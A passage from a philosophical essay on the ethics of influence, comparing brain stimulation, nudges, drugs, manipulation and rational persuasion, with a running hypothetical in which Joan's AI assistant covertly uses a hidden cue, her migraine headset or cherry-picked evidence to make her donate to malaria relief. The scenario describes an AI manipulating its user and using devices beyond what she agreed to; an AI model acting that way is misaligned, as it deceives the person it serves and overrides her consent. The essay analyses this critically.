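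Levy's claim also leaves open what counts as an effect on a person. If only Joan's conviction and her monthly payment count, parity makes the open argument and the stimulation morally equivalent. If it also matters whether she understands why she gives and could have rejected the case for giving, the two affect her differently. On this broader reading, parity comes close to Bublitz and Merkel's view. Both sides then care about control, but they disagree about whether the physical route is a reliable sign of it.

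### Active and passive change

The bioethicists Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer think the important distinction is instead between active and passive interventions. Their proposal comes from the debate about *moral enhancement*, the use of technology to make people behave better. An active intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, requires psychological or behavioural effort from the person it changes. A passive one takes effect without such effort. Their main example is deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a current to the brain. They treat the difference as one of degree and place drugs between therapy and stimulation.

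Focquaert and Schermer argue that effort matters because it lets a person assess a change and respond to it as it happens. Someone in therapy for uncontrolled anger may notice after a few weeks that she is losing a spontaneity she values. She can argue with the therapist, keep some of the changes and resist others, or leave. A passive change is more likely to be abrupt or concealed, which makes it harder to reflect on. They conclude that passive interventions threaten autonomy more, though careful consent procedures can reduce the threat.

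Bublitz doubts that conscious effort is the right test. He imagines a state that holds nationwide screenings of a film about Yezidis who flee enslavement by Islamic State and cross to Europe in a barely seaworthy boat. Many viewers change their opinions on immigration, though all they have done is watch. A person who takes LSD, by contrast, may spend hours examining her altered perceptions and asking herself new questions. Taking the drug could therefore involve more conscious effort than watching the film.

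Bublitz also questions the link between effort and the chance to reflect. Someone can think about the effects of a pill once it wears off and then decide whether to take another. A doctor can switch off deep brain stimulation within minutes, whereas nobody can undo years of psychotherapy. His main counterexample is a stimulator whose settings the patient adjusts herself. She is passive while it works, but she decides what it does to her, so it doesn't undermine her autonomy. It can even increase her control if it lets her adjust functions she can't change by effort alone. It would undermine her autonomy if someone else controlled it without her consent.

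Focquaert and Schermer conceded a good deal in response. They agreed that control matters morally, so long as it includes acting voluntarily and endorsing the change beforehand and afterwards, and they said they would consider treating active participation as one aspect of control. They also clarified that, in their view, people can reflect on the effects of drugs or stimulation, though such reflection is more likely to suffer. Passivity is then a warning sign, much as the physical route is. It is probably the better sign, because it doesn't treat everything that enters through the eyes and ears as safe.

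The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw raised other difficulties, and Schermer and Focquaert (2015) responded in a second reply, also titled *Moral Enhancement*. Shaw points out that a direct change can be gradual. A weekly injection might strengthen someone's empathy slightly each time and leave her months in which to withdraw. An indirect change can be sudden, as when a reckless driver hears a crash victim speak and never drives that way again, and nobody worries about his autonomy. A person may also want to reject a moral argument because its conclusion is inconvenient, and find that she can't. Shaw doesn't think this makes her less autonomous, provided that she could have rejected the argument if she had found it unpersuasive by her own moral reasoning. Shaw's test is whether an influence changes people by giving them good reasons, which raises the separate problem of how to tell engaging someone's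 reason from bypassing it.

Shaw also distinguishes reducing a person's autonomy from failing to respect it, which helps with Joan's case. A natural drop in hormone levels might make someone more cautious without her knowing why, but she would not have lost any autonomy. If another person secretly lowered her hormone levels to make her more cautious, the chemical change could be the same, but that person would have failed to respect her as someone who runs her own life. So an intervention may need consent even when it doesn't reduce the person's ability to govern herself.

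Schermer and Focquaert defend a similar point by separating two meanings of autonomy. One is the right to make your own choices, whatever your reasons. The other is the ability to direct your life by your own convictions and plans. Doctors who treat a patient against her will might improve her ability to direct her life, but they would still infringe her right to choose.

### Cases that cross the line

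Subliminal images and hypnosis are hard cases for anyone who bases a moral distinction on the physical route. Shaw counts both as indirect because they work only if the recipient grasps certain concepts, even if unconsciously, whereas a drug can alter brain chemistry without the recipient grasping anything. Schermer and Focquaert accept the examples and classify them by how active the recipient is. They count subliminal messages as completely passive and hypnosis as nearly so, since most of its effect happens below the level at which the person could direct it.

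An influence can involve perception without involving concepts. Douglas, in *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?*, considers a colour that calms people. Seeing it sets off a subconscious process that weakens a prisoner's aggressive impulses. A drug could weaken the same impulses chemically. Douglas denies that this difference in route matters morally. He mentions three reasons someone might give for allowing only influence through perception: the alternative may be less transparent to the person, harder for him to monitor, or impossible to resist. But the prisoner may know as little about what the colour is doing to him as he would about a drug in his food, and he may be no better able to resist it.

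The senses are not necessary for control either. In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) describe three attempts to make you believe that the Earth is flat. In the first, someone talks to you, and you weigh up his words and his credibility. In the second, you hear the same words because a device stimulates your auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. In the third, a device stimulates your brain so that you come to believe the idea without assessing it at all. They argue that only the third involves a clear loss of control, although the second also bypasses the ears.

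A crude version of the stimulated voice already exists. Zohny and colleagues cite an experiment in which three people played a game like Tetris through linked brain interfaces. Two of them told the third whether to rotate a falling block. The equipment conveyed their advice by stimulating the back of his brain, which made him see a flash of light. The senders sometimes gave false signals on purpose, so he had to judge whether to believe them. He had as much chance to assess the advice as if they had spoken it aloud.

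Suppose the AI used Joan's headset this way to let her hear the whole case for bed nets, including the objections, as a voice in her head. She would have reason to complain, since she agreed to a migraine treatment and can't shut out the voice by covering her ears. But she could still think the argument over and reject it, which she couldn't do if pulses installed the conviction. Her complaint would be about the unwanted use of the headset, and she would have the same complaint if the voice only read her the weather forecast.

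Unlike subliminal images, drugs that sharpen deliberation act directly on the brain, yet they may support a person's control. Danaher imagines a drug that dampens activity in circuits associated with prejudice, so that an official deciding how to share out food among starving villagers can consider them more impartially. He contrasts it with apps that recommend a good deed and reward the user for doing it. The apps may improve what people do without helping them understand why, and people who rely on them may lose their capacity for judgement through disuse. A drug could instead change how a person perceives and weighs moral considerations. Danaher therefore argues, contrary to the usual suspicion, that technologies acting inside the brain are less likely than external ones like these apps to bypass conscious moral reasoning.

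Danaher presents this as a bet on how technology will develop, and he assumes that the drugs work. Even if they do, the claim is more plausible for some drugs than for others. A drug that keeps Joan alert leaves her equally able to find flaws in arguments for and against giving. His other example, a substance that heightens legislators' moral emotions during a debate on social justice, isn't neutral in this way. If the AI raised Joan's empathy just before telling her about children with malaria, it would make her more likely to reach the conclusion it was arguing for.

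Even the neutral drug raises a question of consent. Suppose the AI secretly used the headset to make Joan more alert and then gave her the open argument. She would have more control than usual over what she came to believe, but none over whether her brain received the treatment. Bublitz's talk of control can refer to either. A rule protecting her control over her beliefs would allow the secret pulses unless it also protected her say over what others do to her brain. This second protection matches the right to choose that Schermer and Focquaert distinguish from the ability to direct one's life.

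People can also influence themselves indirectly. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* quotes an example from Douglas in which someone thinks he ought to care more about the global poor but can't summon much sympathy, so he sets up his television to keep showing him things that will stir it. The television works on his feelings without giving him any new argument, but this seems acceptable because he chose it for a reason of his own. If the AI set up Joan's television in the same way without telling her, the route and the effect would be the same, but the influence would be close to the hidden cue.

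A rule could still give the physical route a smaller role. Ligthart, in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, argues that directness shouldn't decide whether someone has infringed the right, since threats and harassment can harm a mind without touching the brain. He suggests that directness may matter later, when a court asks whether the infringement was justified. An intervention that gives its target less opportunity to control it would then need a stronger justification.

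### Which of Joan's four versions differ?

The sensory definition, like the narrow reading of the consent rule, picks out only the brain stimulation. The near-ban on direct intervention in *Why Means Matter* would apply to the stimulation. The hidden cue would start with a presumption in its favour, although Bublitz might say that a pattern nobody can notice is hardly an exercise of free speech.

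The offence Bublitz and Merkel propose divides the cases differently. The hidden cue and the stimulation both undermine Joan's control, so both could be crimes if the change in her values is severe enough. The open argument would not be a crime. The selected evidence is harder to place, because Joan examines everything the AI tells her but can't examine what it leaves out. Whether the AI exploits a mental weakness depends on whether trusting a well-informed source counts as one.

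Under Levy's principle, the route alone never makes one version morally different from another. The hidden cue and the stimulation are morally equivalent, provided the pulses carry no extra physical risk, because both give Joan the same conviction and leave her equally unaware of where it came from. The open argument can differ morally from both if her understanding and her chance to disagree count among the effects.

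On Focquaert and Schermer's distinction, the open argument and the selected evidence are active, because Joan thinks the matter over in both cases, while the hidden cue and the stimulation are passive. This comes closest to the common reaction that the hidden cue is about as bad as the stimulation. But it gives no reason to object to the selected evidence, where Joan really does think but the AI has chosen what she thinks about.

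Zohny and colleagues say an influence threatens *mental integrity* only if it bypasses rational control and also reliably leaves people feeling alienated from their own thoughts, as some patients with deep brain stimulation have reported. Joan is content with her new conviction in every version. If the pulses reliably left people content, they would not threaten her mental integrity in this sense, though they would still bypass her reasoning and so undermine her autonomy. A rule that applied only when people felt alienated would therefore not cover an AI that could make them feel at home with whatever it had put into their minds.

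So only the sensory definition and the near-ban built on it separate the hidden cue from the stimulation. The cases of the calming colour and the stimulated voice count against drawing the line there. The open argument passes every test, even when the AI is so persuasive that anyone in Joan's place would have agreed. It reaches her through her senses, she makes the effort, and she can question each sentence, although no question she could ask would have changed her answer.

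## Is the line between engaging a person's reason and bypassing it?

The hidden cue and the brain stimulation reach Joan by different routes, but neither gives her anything to think about. A consent rule based on this similarity could let anyone change a person's mind by engaging her reason, but require her permission for any influence that bypasses or subverts her reason, whether it comes through a headset or a recipe.

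Many ordinary influences don't clearly engage a person's reason or bypass it. In the *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer*, Simon Gaus mentions yoga and moral education. Both take effort, but people often aren't aware enough of their effects to reflect on them. Someone who takes up yoga for her back may become more patient with her colleagues without ever considering whether she should.

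The word "bypass" also doesn't cover many of the influences people object to. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby separates influences that bypass reason from those that counter it, according to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The hidden cue bypasses Joan's reason because she is never aware of it and so can't evaluate it. A charity collector who shames her into giving counters her reason, because the shame, though she is fully conscious of it, pushes her to act against her own judgement. A rule about reason needs an account of what is wrong in both cases, and philosophers who write about manipulation have offered several.

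### What makes an influence manipulative?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think manipulation is wrong because it is hidden. They define it as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides, a definition El-Sayed and colleagues quote. This explains why it matters that Joan doesn't notice the cue. If she knew about it, she could allow for it, as shoppers do when they remind themselves that £9.99 is almost £10.

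The philosopher Michael Klenk has argued that manipulation need not be covert. Guilt trips seem to support this. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty to get her to change her plans, she may see exactly what he is doing and still give in. One could reply that something is still hidden from her, namely that she has no good reason to feel so guilty. But then the problem is the unwarranted guilt, and the secrecy matters only because it helps produce that guilt.

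Robert Noggle argues in a 2025 book on manipulation that a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. If Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about her plans when she has nothing to feel guilty about, he manipulates her. If her plans break a promise to a sick friend, he may only be reminding her of something that ought to trouble her.

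The hidden cue tests Noggle's account, because the AI may be right that Joan ought to give. If it is, her new conviction is true and her concern for the children is appropriate. To find a mistake, we have to consider how she came to the conviction as well as its content, and say that she is wrong to be so sure without having seen any evidence. We can then use Noggle's account to condemn the cue, but only if we count a groundless state of mind as different from a well-founded one with the same content.

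In a third group of accounts, manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people think. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. An AI could tell Joan that children will die if she stops paying, instead of telling her that they will survive if she continues. Both statements are true and openly convey the same fact, but the AI has chosen the one that draws on a known bias. The problem with these accounts is that people rely on mental shortcuts all the time, often sensibly, as when they trust a doctor. An account of this kind therefore needs a way to tell which shortcuts are weaknesses.

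All three accounts give grounds to object to the hidden cue and the stimulation, and to find fault with the selected evidence. They explain why such influences are wrong in themselves, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. They don't yet explain when permission would remove it.

### Farahany's line

Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, gives consent a larger role. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), she proposes her own line between persuasion and manipulation. In an interview with Thought Economics, *A new dawn of brain tracking and hacking is coming*, she mentions a chapter on how others intentionally target the shortcuts our brains use. Her comments on two marketing techniques in a Carnegie Council podcast indicate where she thinks persuasion becomes a problem.

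One example is neuromarketing, in which companies record the brain activity of volunteers watching an advertisement because they think this activity predicts interest better than what people report. They then revise the advertisement until it gets the response they want. Many people feel that this bypasses the conscious mind. Farahany is less troubled, because she thinks that a mind always mixes conscious and unconscious influences, and that neuromarketing mostly helps companies give people more of what they want. So she doesn't think an influence is impermissible just because it works partly outside awareness.

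The other technique is dream incubation. The brewer Coors couldn't advertise at the Super Bowl, so it turned to a researcher who studied the suggestible state just after waking. People who saw images or heard a soundscape in that state went back to sleep and later reported refreshing dreams of mountains and water. Farahany has no objection if someone agrees to this, for instance to treat traumatic memories. But she calls it "profoundly problematic" to do it without consent, whether to sell beer or to shift someone's politics. For example, a watch could detect when its owner stirs, and a bedside speaker could then play the sounds.

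For Farahany, the important question seems to be whether people keep authority over their own minds. She wants human rights bodies to recognise a right to cognitive liberty that includes self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. This leaves room for consent, since people can exercise that authority by letting someone else influence them. It is less clear what her view implies about weak unconscious influences on people who are awake. She would surely object to a cue that gave Joan a lasting new conviction, but a fainter cue that only made Joan slightly more likely to read a leaflet might not differ much from a well-tested advertisement.

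### Would it still work if she knew?

A practical test that avoids some of these questions is whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it worked. A sound argument usually would, unlike a lie. If the AI told Joan that it had picked its studies to win her over, she would probably ask to see the others.

Critics of nudges often have this test in mind. The philosopher Luc Bovens says that some nudges "work better in the dark". Ivanković (2023), in *What (if anything) morally separates environmental from neurochemical behavioral interventions?*, reviews some of the evidence, which is mixed. In one study, researchers told people that a default was steering their choices about future medical care, and most still went along with it. Ivanković points out that they may have decided they agreed with it, in which case the default no longer worked as a nudge. In another study, the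 way medical options were framed stopped affecting patients once they had filled in a simple questionnaire. Thomas Douglas cites an experiment in which healthy food in a prominent position sold equally well whether or not customers knew why it was there.

Even with better evidence, the test would rule out some innocent influences. Suppose a patient agrees that her doctor may replace her painkillers with a placebo at some point in the next year, without telling her when. The placebo may help only while she doesn't know she is taking it, yet the doctor doesn't wrong her. Ivanković describes a university that announces it will use techniques to promote health and prints the details in optional booklets, which students who want the help can leave unread.

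Some influences that deserve suspicion also pass the test. A charity can show a film of a child with malaria and add that it chose this child because her face moves donors most, and the film will move them anyway. Many guilt trips still work after the target has recognised them. Some open appeals to emotion are fair, since pity can make people take in a fact they already knew, but the test doesn't distinguish these from the unfair ones.

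The test's worst mistake is that, taken literally, it would clear brain stimulation, the influence that people find most alarming. Ivanković mentions a thought experiment by Christian Coons and Michael Weber in which someone tells you what a love potion does and then forcibly injects you with it. You fall in love even though you know what the potion is doing. In the same way, the pulses would still produce Joan's conviction if the AI explained them to her in full.

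One way to repair the test is to ask whether knowing about the influence would let the person avoid its effect. The stimulation fails this version, while the placebo passes, because a patient who knew she was taking it could lose the benefit. But this version gives the wrong result for lies and mathematical proofs. A lie passes, because anyone who knows it is a lie can disbelieve it. A proof fails, because anyone who follows it has to believe the theorem, even if they know how proofs work. The proof is acceptable because it convinces people by showing them a reason for the conclusion, so the test depends on an account of what it is to give someone a reason.

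### Can a nudge give reasons?

Nudges have become the main test case for such accounts because they seem to fall between argument and force. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* gives the example of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. The placement gives customers no information about health and leaves them free to buy something else, but it makes them more likely to choose the healthy food. Critics say this fails to treat customers as rational agents.

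Andreas Schmidt rejects the complaints that nudges work through irrational processes and that they make people less rational. He defends an *ecological* conception of rationality, in which a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably helps a person achieve her ends, given her psychological makeup and the type of environment she is in. Quick and unconscious shortcuts can meet that standard. For example, someone who tends to take the first food she sees, and who wants to live long enough to know her grandchildren, decides better by her own standards when she sees the salad first.

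Neil Levy goes further and argues that nudges usually work "by giving us reasons". He relies on evidence that people treat a prominently placed option as a recommendation. Following other people's recommendations is often sensible, so following an implicit one can be too. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he considers findings that people who resist evidence against a favourite belief will respond to it if someone presents it suitably. Such a presentation is arguably a nudge, yet it leads people to follow the evidence more closely.

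If Schmidt and Levy are right, an influence can engage someone's reason without her noticing. That would help defend cafeteria nudges. It would also make it harder to condemn Joan's hidden cue merely because she didn't deliberate.

### Douglas's thirsty prisoners

Douglas has argued that these defences of nudging prove too much. He begins an earlier chapter with an employer who makes his staff wear scalp electrodes that deliver a motivating current while they work. Most people find this objectionable, but he thinks it hard to say why it is worse than the interference from some surroundings that people accept. He tests the defences with a milder case. A prison cafeteria is so cool that the prisoners drink too little. The staff announce that they will spray a thirst hormone into the air, and then do so. The body makes the same hormone when it lacks water. The prisoners can't eat elsewhere,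 and some drink water they would otherwise have left.

Applied to this case, Schmidt's defence runs as follows:

1. An influence treats people as rational if it neither works through irrational processes nor makes their decisions less rational. (Schmidt assumes this without stating it.)
2. A process is rational to the extent that it reliably helps people achieve their ends in their environment.
3. Thirst generally helps people achieve their ends by keeping them healthy, and the hormone makes it do so more reliably in a cold room.
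4. So the spray treats the prisoners as rational.

Douglas expects most readers to reject the conclusion. They might object that reason isn't involved because the hormone acts on the body. But nudges also involve bodily processes, such as light passing through the eye. So does a remark by the staff that spinach is full of vitamins, which has to make an eardrum vibrate. Readers could reply that only the last step before the decision should count. Douglas then changes the example so that the prisoners notice their thirst, think about whether they want a drink, and then decide. The last step is now reasoning, but the spray still seems to disregard them as rational agents.

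A more promising reply is that the spray gives the prisoners no reasons. Schmidt would then need Levy's help to show that nudges do give people reasons. Douglas doubts that nudges do this by making recommendations. He imagines someone who takes every receipt she finds on the pavement as advice to visit the shop that issued it. Occasionally somebody has dropped one as advice, but even then she doesn't recognise it as such, because she would have taken any receipt that way. Similarly, cafeteria customers respond to food at eye level whether the manager put it there for their health or to save time restocking.

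Levy could say instead that the placement expresses the thought "you have a reason to choose this", and that it gives people this reason if their response depends on whether they have it. A nudge towards healthy food might, for example, work best on people with high blood sugar. Douglas answers that the spray can do the same. The staff use it because they judge that the prisoners have reason to drink, so the spray expresses that judgement as much as the placement expresses one about food. The prisoners' response would also depend on their having this reason if the hormone worked better the more dehydrated they were. Ivanković, who would like to distinguish nudges from drugs, admits that he sees no obvious answer.

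The weakest step is the inference from the staff's motive to what the spray expresses. If a neighbour waters your plants because she thinks they are dry, she hasn't told you that they are dry. Joan's hidden cue is a stronger example. Suppose the AI uses the cue because it judges that Joan has reason to give, and the cue affects only people who can afford to. Her response then tracks her reasons quite well, but she has no idea what they are and can't look for a flaw in them. It seems natural to say that someone gives you a reason only if you can identify and assess it. This condition excludes the spray, but also the salad at eye level, so Levy can't use it to defend nudges.

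### The mere substitution defence

Defenders of nudging have another argument, which doesn't mention reason at all. Some food has to be at eye level, so customers will be influenced in some direction whatever the manager does. Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, states it like this:

1. All the influences that the intervention has on people's choices are of a kind that would have been there without it.
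2. An intervention that has only such influences does not wrong the people it affects.
3. So the intervention does not wrong them.

The defence depends on what counts as a difference in kind. It can't matter whether Jack or Jill arranged the shelves, so Douglas counts only differences that make the new influence morally worse than the old one. Two obvious candidates are intention and direction. The manager intends to influence customers, whereas a random arrangement has no purpose, and the new arrangement usually favours different food. Anyone who uses the defence must say that these differences don't always make an influence worse.

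Douglas then describes a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air. Customers who inhale it feel a mild desire for flavours that vegetables tend to have. Chemistry was already affecting their choices before they came in. The hormone angiotensin II helps determine how thirsty they are, and low blood sugar makes them hungry and impatient. The spray replaces some chemical influences with others, intentionally and in a new direction, but defenders of nudging have already said that this need not matter.

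They could object that the drug would have a stronger or stranger effect than the chemistry it replaces. Douglas answers that the dose could be small, and that nudges also change how strong influences are and how they feel, since vegetables at eye level don't attract people in quite the way bottled water does.

A better objection is that the spray interferes with the customers' bodies. Douglas accepts that the spray might infringe a right to bodily integrity and that a nudge doesn't. But philosophers usually derive that right from a deeper one, such as personal autonomy, and critics of nudging say that nudges infringe the deeper right too. Defenders reply that a nudge is harmless if the public knows about such techniques, if people can easily avoid it and if it doesn't exploit irrationality. The spray could meet the same conditions. The government could announce that some cafeterias use it,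 and customers could ask the staff and eat elsewhere, but Douglas thinks it would still seem wrong.

### Accept the spray, distrust the nudge or find a difference

A defender could respond by accepting that a mild, publicly known and avoidable spray wrongs nobody. Hardly anyone would object, for example, to a ventilation system that changes the oxygen level in a building and so how well people concentrate, a case Ivanković discusses and credits to Douglas. But the defender would then have to allow neurointerventions without consent in at least some cases, and explain why Joan's headset isn't one of them. That explanation would have to rely mostly on the strength of the effect.

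Another response is to reject the second premise and say that replacing an accident with a plan can wrong someone. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think this is true of nudges, because deliberately shaping someone's choice imposes one person's will on another even when chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly. The crowded subway car example supports this view, since the bumping Jones couldn't avoid didn't excuse the bump he planned.

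AI systems give a further reason to doubt the premise that replacing one unnoticed influence with another never wrongs anyone. Any recipe an AI writes will affect the reader in some ways she doesn't notice. If the premise were true, the company behind Joan's AI could defend the hidden cue by saying that its recipes were bound to influence her somehow. A premise that allows this defense can't be right. We can reject it without condemning every salad bar, because a very small wrong may be easy to justify. But nudgers would have to justify what they do by its effects and its openness, not only by the fact that some influence is inevitable.

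Defenders of nudging could also look for a moral difference between nudges and drugs. They might simply insist that there is one, but Douglas points out that a bare intuition is weaker support than an intuition with a reason behind it. Ivanković offers reasons. He compares pairs of cases with equally strong effects, such as a doctor who wears a white coat so that patients will trust her and a doctor who sprays the room with oxytocin, a hormone that increases trust. He finds three differences, none of which he considers decisive by itself:

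- The oxytocin enters the patient's body. Ivanković gives this limited weight, because a vanilla scent with the same effect would also enter through the nose, and few people would call it a bodily violation.
- A patient who knows about white coats may be able to keep the coat from affecting her at all. One who knows about the oxytocin can only resist the trust after it has begun, unless she holds her breath. Outsiders can also spot a white coat and complain about it, whereas detecting a hormone takes equipment.
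- The doctor has to wear something, but she doesn't have to spray anything.

Ivanković concludes that the differences together justify treating drugs as more troubling. That is plausible when drugs are compared with white coats and cafeterias, but much less so when they are compared with an AI that talks. On the features Ivanković thinks important, the AI's hidden cue is more like the oxytocin than the white coat. Joan could not avoid a pattern she is unable to notice, even if somebody told her it was there. No other customers could warn her, because the AI writes its messages for her alone. The AI does have to choose some words, as the doctor has to choose some clothes, but it doesn't need a pattern that makes people charitable in order to help with a tax return.

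### DeepMind's taxonomy

El-Sayed and colleagues define the difference between engaging and exploiting a mind in terms that developers could apply to a model's output. They divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Persuasion, which they say a person can at least theoretically resist, includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. In both, AI output is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decisions.

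The paper distinguishes harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process. Good reasons can lead to a bad outcome, as when someone persuades you to cook a child a nutritious meal and neither of you knows the child is allergic to it. Manipulation does some harm through its process even if the outcome is good. El-Sayed and colleagues think existing safeguards focus on outcomes, so they study the *mechanisms*, meaning the psychological processes through which a model persuades, and the model features that trigger them. They consider the risk new because an AI can adapt its tactics to each reply, influence someone gradually over a long conversation, and talk to far more people than any human reviewer could monitor.

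Looking at mechanisms gives developers something to test. They can try to provoke a model into manipulating people, or train another model to flag manipulative passages. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments grew out of this approach. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid research on exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

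The dispute about nudges also affects the definition of manipulation. If Schmidt is right that many shortcuts are rational, an AI that puts the best option first uses a shortcut without making anyone decide worse. The clause about undermining people's decisions is meant to allow such cases. But whether a message undermines someone's decision depends on what she knows and how she takes it. A reminder that children are dying may focus Joan's mind one evening and overwhelm her on another, so a program that checks only the wording will often be unable to tell whether the message undermines her decision.

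There is also a gap at the other end of the scale, where influence is irresistible. Suppose the AI's open argument suits Joan so well that nobody in her position could have resisted it. The argument gives her sound reasons, as rational persuasion does, but it isn't persuasion if persuasion must be resistible. It isn't coercion or exploitation either, because the AI neither threatens her nor takes unfair advantage of her circumstances.

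## Can sound argument wrong the person it persuades?

Philosophers usually treat rational persuasion as the innocent alternative to manipulation, because it leaves people to make up their own minds. On this view, Joan has no complaint about the open argument, even if it was irresistible. She might have no complaint about the selected evidence either, because everything the AI told her about the bed nets was true and relevant.

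Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, argue that giving someone reasons can wrong her, though other considerations may outweigh the wrong. They define rational persuasion strictly, so that nobody can dismiss their examples as something else. You rationally persuade someone of a conclusion if you bring her to accept it only by giving her reasons, she accepts it because she recognises some of those reasons, and you intend all of this. A reason has to be a fact that really supports the conclusion, and you have to state it. Suppose you phone a friend to warn her that her old mobile is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but she notices how bad the line is and decides to buy a new phone. Your call changed her mind, but you didn't rationally persuade her, because she didn't act on the reasons you gave.

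An AI may not intend anything, in which case it can't meet the last condition. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, avoids this problem by treating the AI as a technology of persuasion and whoever deploys it as the persuader. In Joan's case, the persuader would be the company that runs her AI.

### Wrongful rational persuasion

Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make an influence wrong. The influence may interfere with a person's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone who has no standing to influence her in that way. They then describe people who offer only reasons but whose persuasion still has some of these features.

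The philosopher Claudia Mills gives the example of a politician who talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood and doesn't mention his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support, but not about his plan to cut funding for AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything and it is reasonable to focus on what an audience cares about most. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses his topics by what will win votes. The lobbying group may care as much about medical research as about gay rights, and its members may take his silence to mean that he has nothing important to tell them about it.

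In another example, Daphne knows that the shop round the corner is unexpectedly closed, and she wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that the sign in the window lists these hours, and that several regular customers have said nothing about a closure. All of this is true and would usually be good evidence. Charles comes to believe, falsely, that the shop is open, and he may walk there for nothing.

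The politician and Daphne both leave something out, so a defender could reply that real rational persuasion leaves out nothing important. Bertha's case isn't open to that reply. She has just discovered that she is pregnant and hasn't decided whether to end the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, presses good arguments for one option on her unasked. Even if Alice is right and omits nothing, it isn't her place. Bertha may not have had time to think for herself yet, or she may already have made an appointment, in which case Alice is likely to unsettle her. A close friend would have more standing, and Alice would be less at fault if she made clear that the choice was Bertha's. Someone might object that Alice's real fault is meddling, and that asking Bertha which way she was leaning would be just as meddlesome. But arguing adds to the fault, because it can draw Bertha into weighing Alice's considerations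 before she has worked out her own.

Mitchell and Douglas think these wrongs are more likely online. The amount of material is immense, people can reach huge audiences quickly, algorithms match messages to the users most likely to respond, and strangers say things they wouldn't say in person. They are cautious about how well targeting works. Before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas, targeted Facebook advertisements had almost no effect on turnout overall, but those about abortion raised it by 1.86 percentage points among women in competitive districts.

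Persuaders like Daphne have a lot of material to choose from. Someone who wants people to doubt that humans are changing the climate can quickly collect enough true but unrepresentative facts to impress a layperson. In an experiment that Mitchell and Douglas cite, participants learned that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, and also that 31,000 supposed scientists had signed a petition against the idea. The two claims cancelled each other out, and participants' estimates of the scientific consensus did not change significantly.

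*Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, describes a debate about healthy eating in which both camps can cite scientific studies. A layperson can't tell which has the better case, so she may change her diet radically just because one side reached her first. Joan talks to her AI most evenings, so it could be the first to reach her on almost any subject without needing luck.

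Even if the AI argues openly, it may lack the standing to raise the subject of Joan's giving. She went to it for help with recipes and her tax return. An old friend might reasonably ask her why she gives so little away, but an accountant who asked while filling in her return would be overstepping. The AI doesn't gain standing by being good at arguing or by knowing a lot about her. It would gain some if she invited it to discuss the subject.

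### Reasons as paternalism

Alice's arguments may also insult Bertha by implying that she couldn't have reached a good decision alone. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when the person offering them acts from distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is hers to decide. Suppose a woman tells her father about a job offer, and within the hour he sends her a list of arguments against taking it. Even if the arguments are all good, by sending them before she has had a chance to think, he suggests that she would have missed them. Mitchell and Douglas draw on Tsai for their point about timing, and give the example of a teacher who at first withholds her opinion of a philosophical idea so that the learner can consider the idea directly.

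In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, Davis (2017) agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but argues that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. If he is right, the daughter consents by asking her father what he thinks, and so loses her complaint. On Tsai's account, asking removes the intrusion, but her father's answer may still show that he doesn't trust her to think.

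Distrust can also stop people from arguing at all. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, relies on the premise that engaging others in persuasion is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If so, a father who says nothing because he thinks his daughter can't follow an argument disrespects her too. A rule against giving people reasons they didn't ask for would therefore have a drawback even for those it was meant to protect.

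A paternalist acts for the good of the person he influences, so the charge of paternalism doesn't quite fit Joan's AI, which aims to protect children from malaria. But Bondy (2024) suggests that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that the persuader interferes with someone's inquiry to improve her beliefs. The AI could be doing this in the second version of Joan's story, if it left out the weaker studies to keep her from drawing the wrong conclusion.

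### Rational manipulation

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a persuader who does exactly this. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her strongly pro-choice view. She accepts the facts but thinks they would mislead him, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions for it:

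1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such things out.

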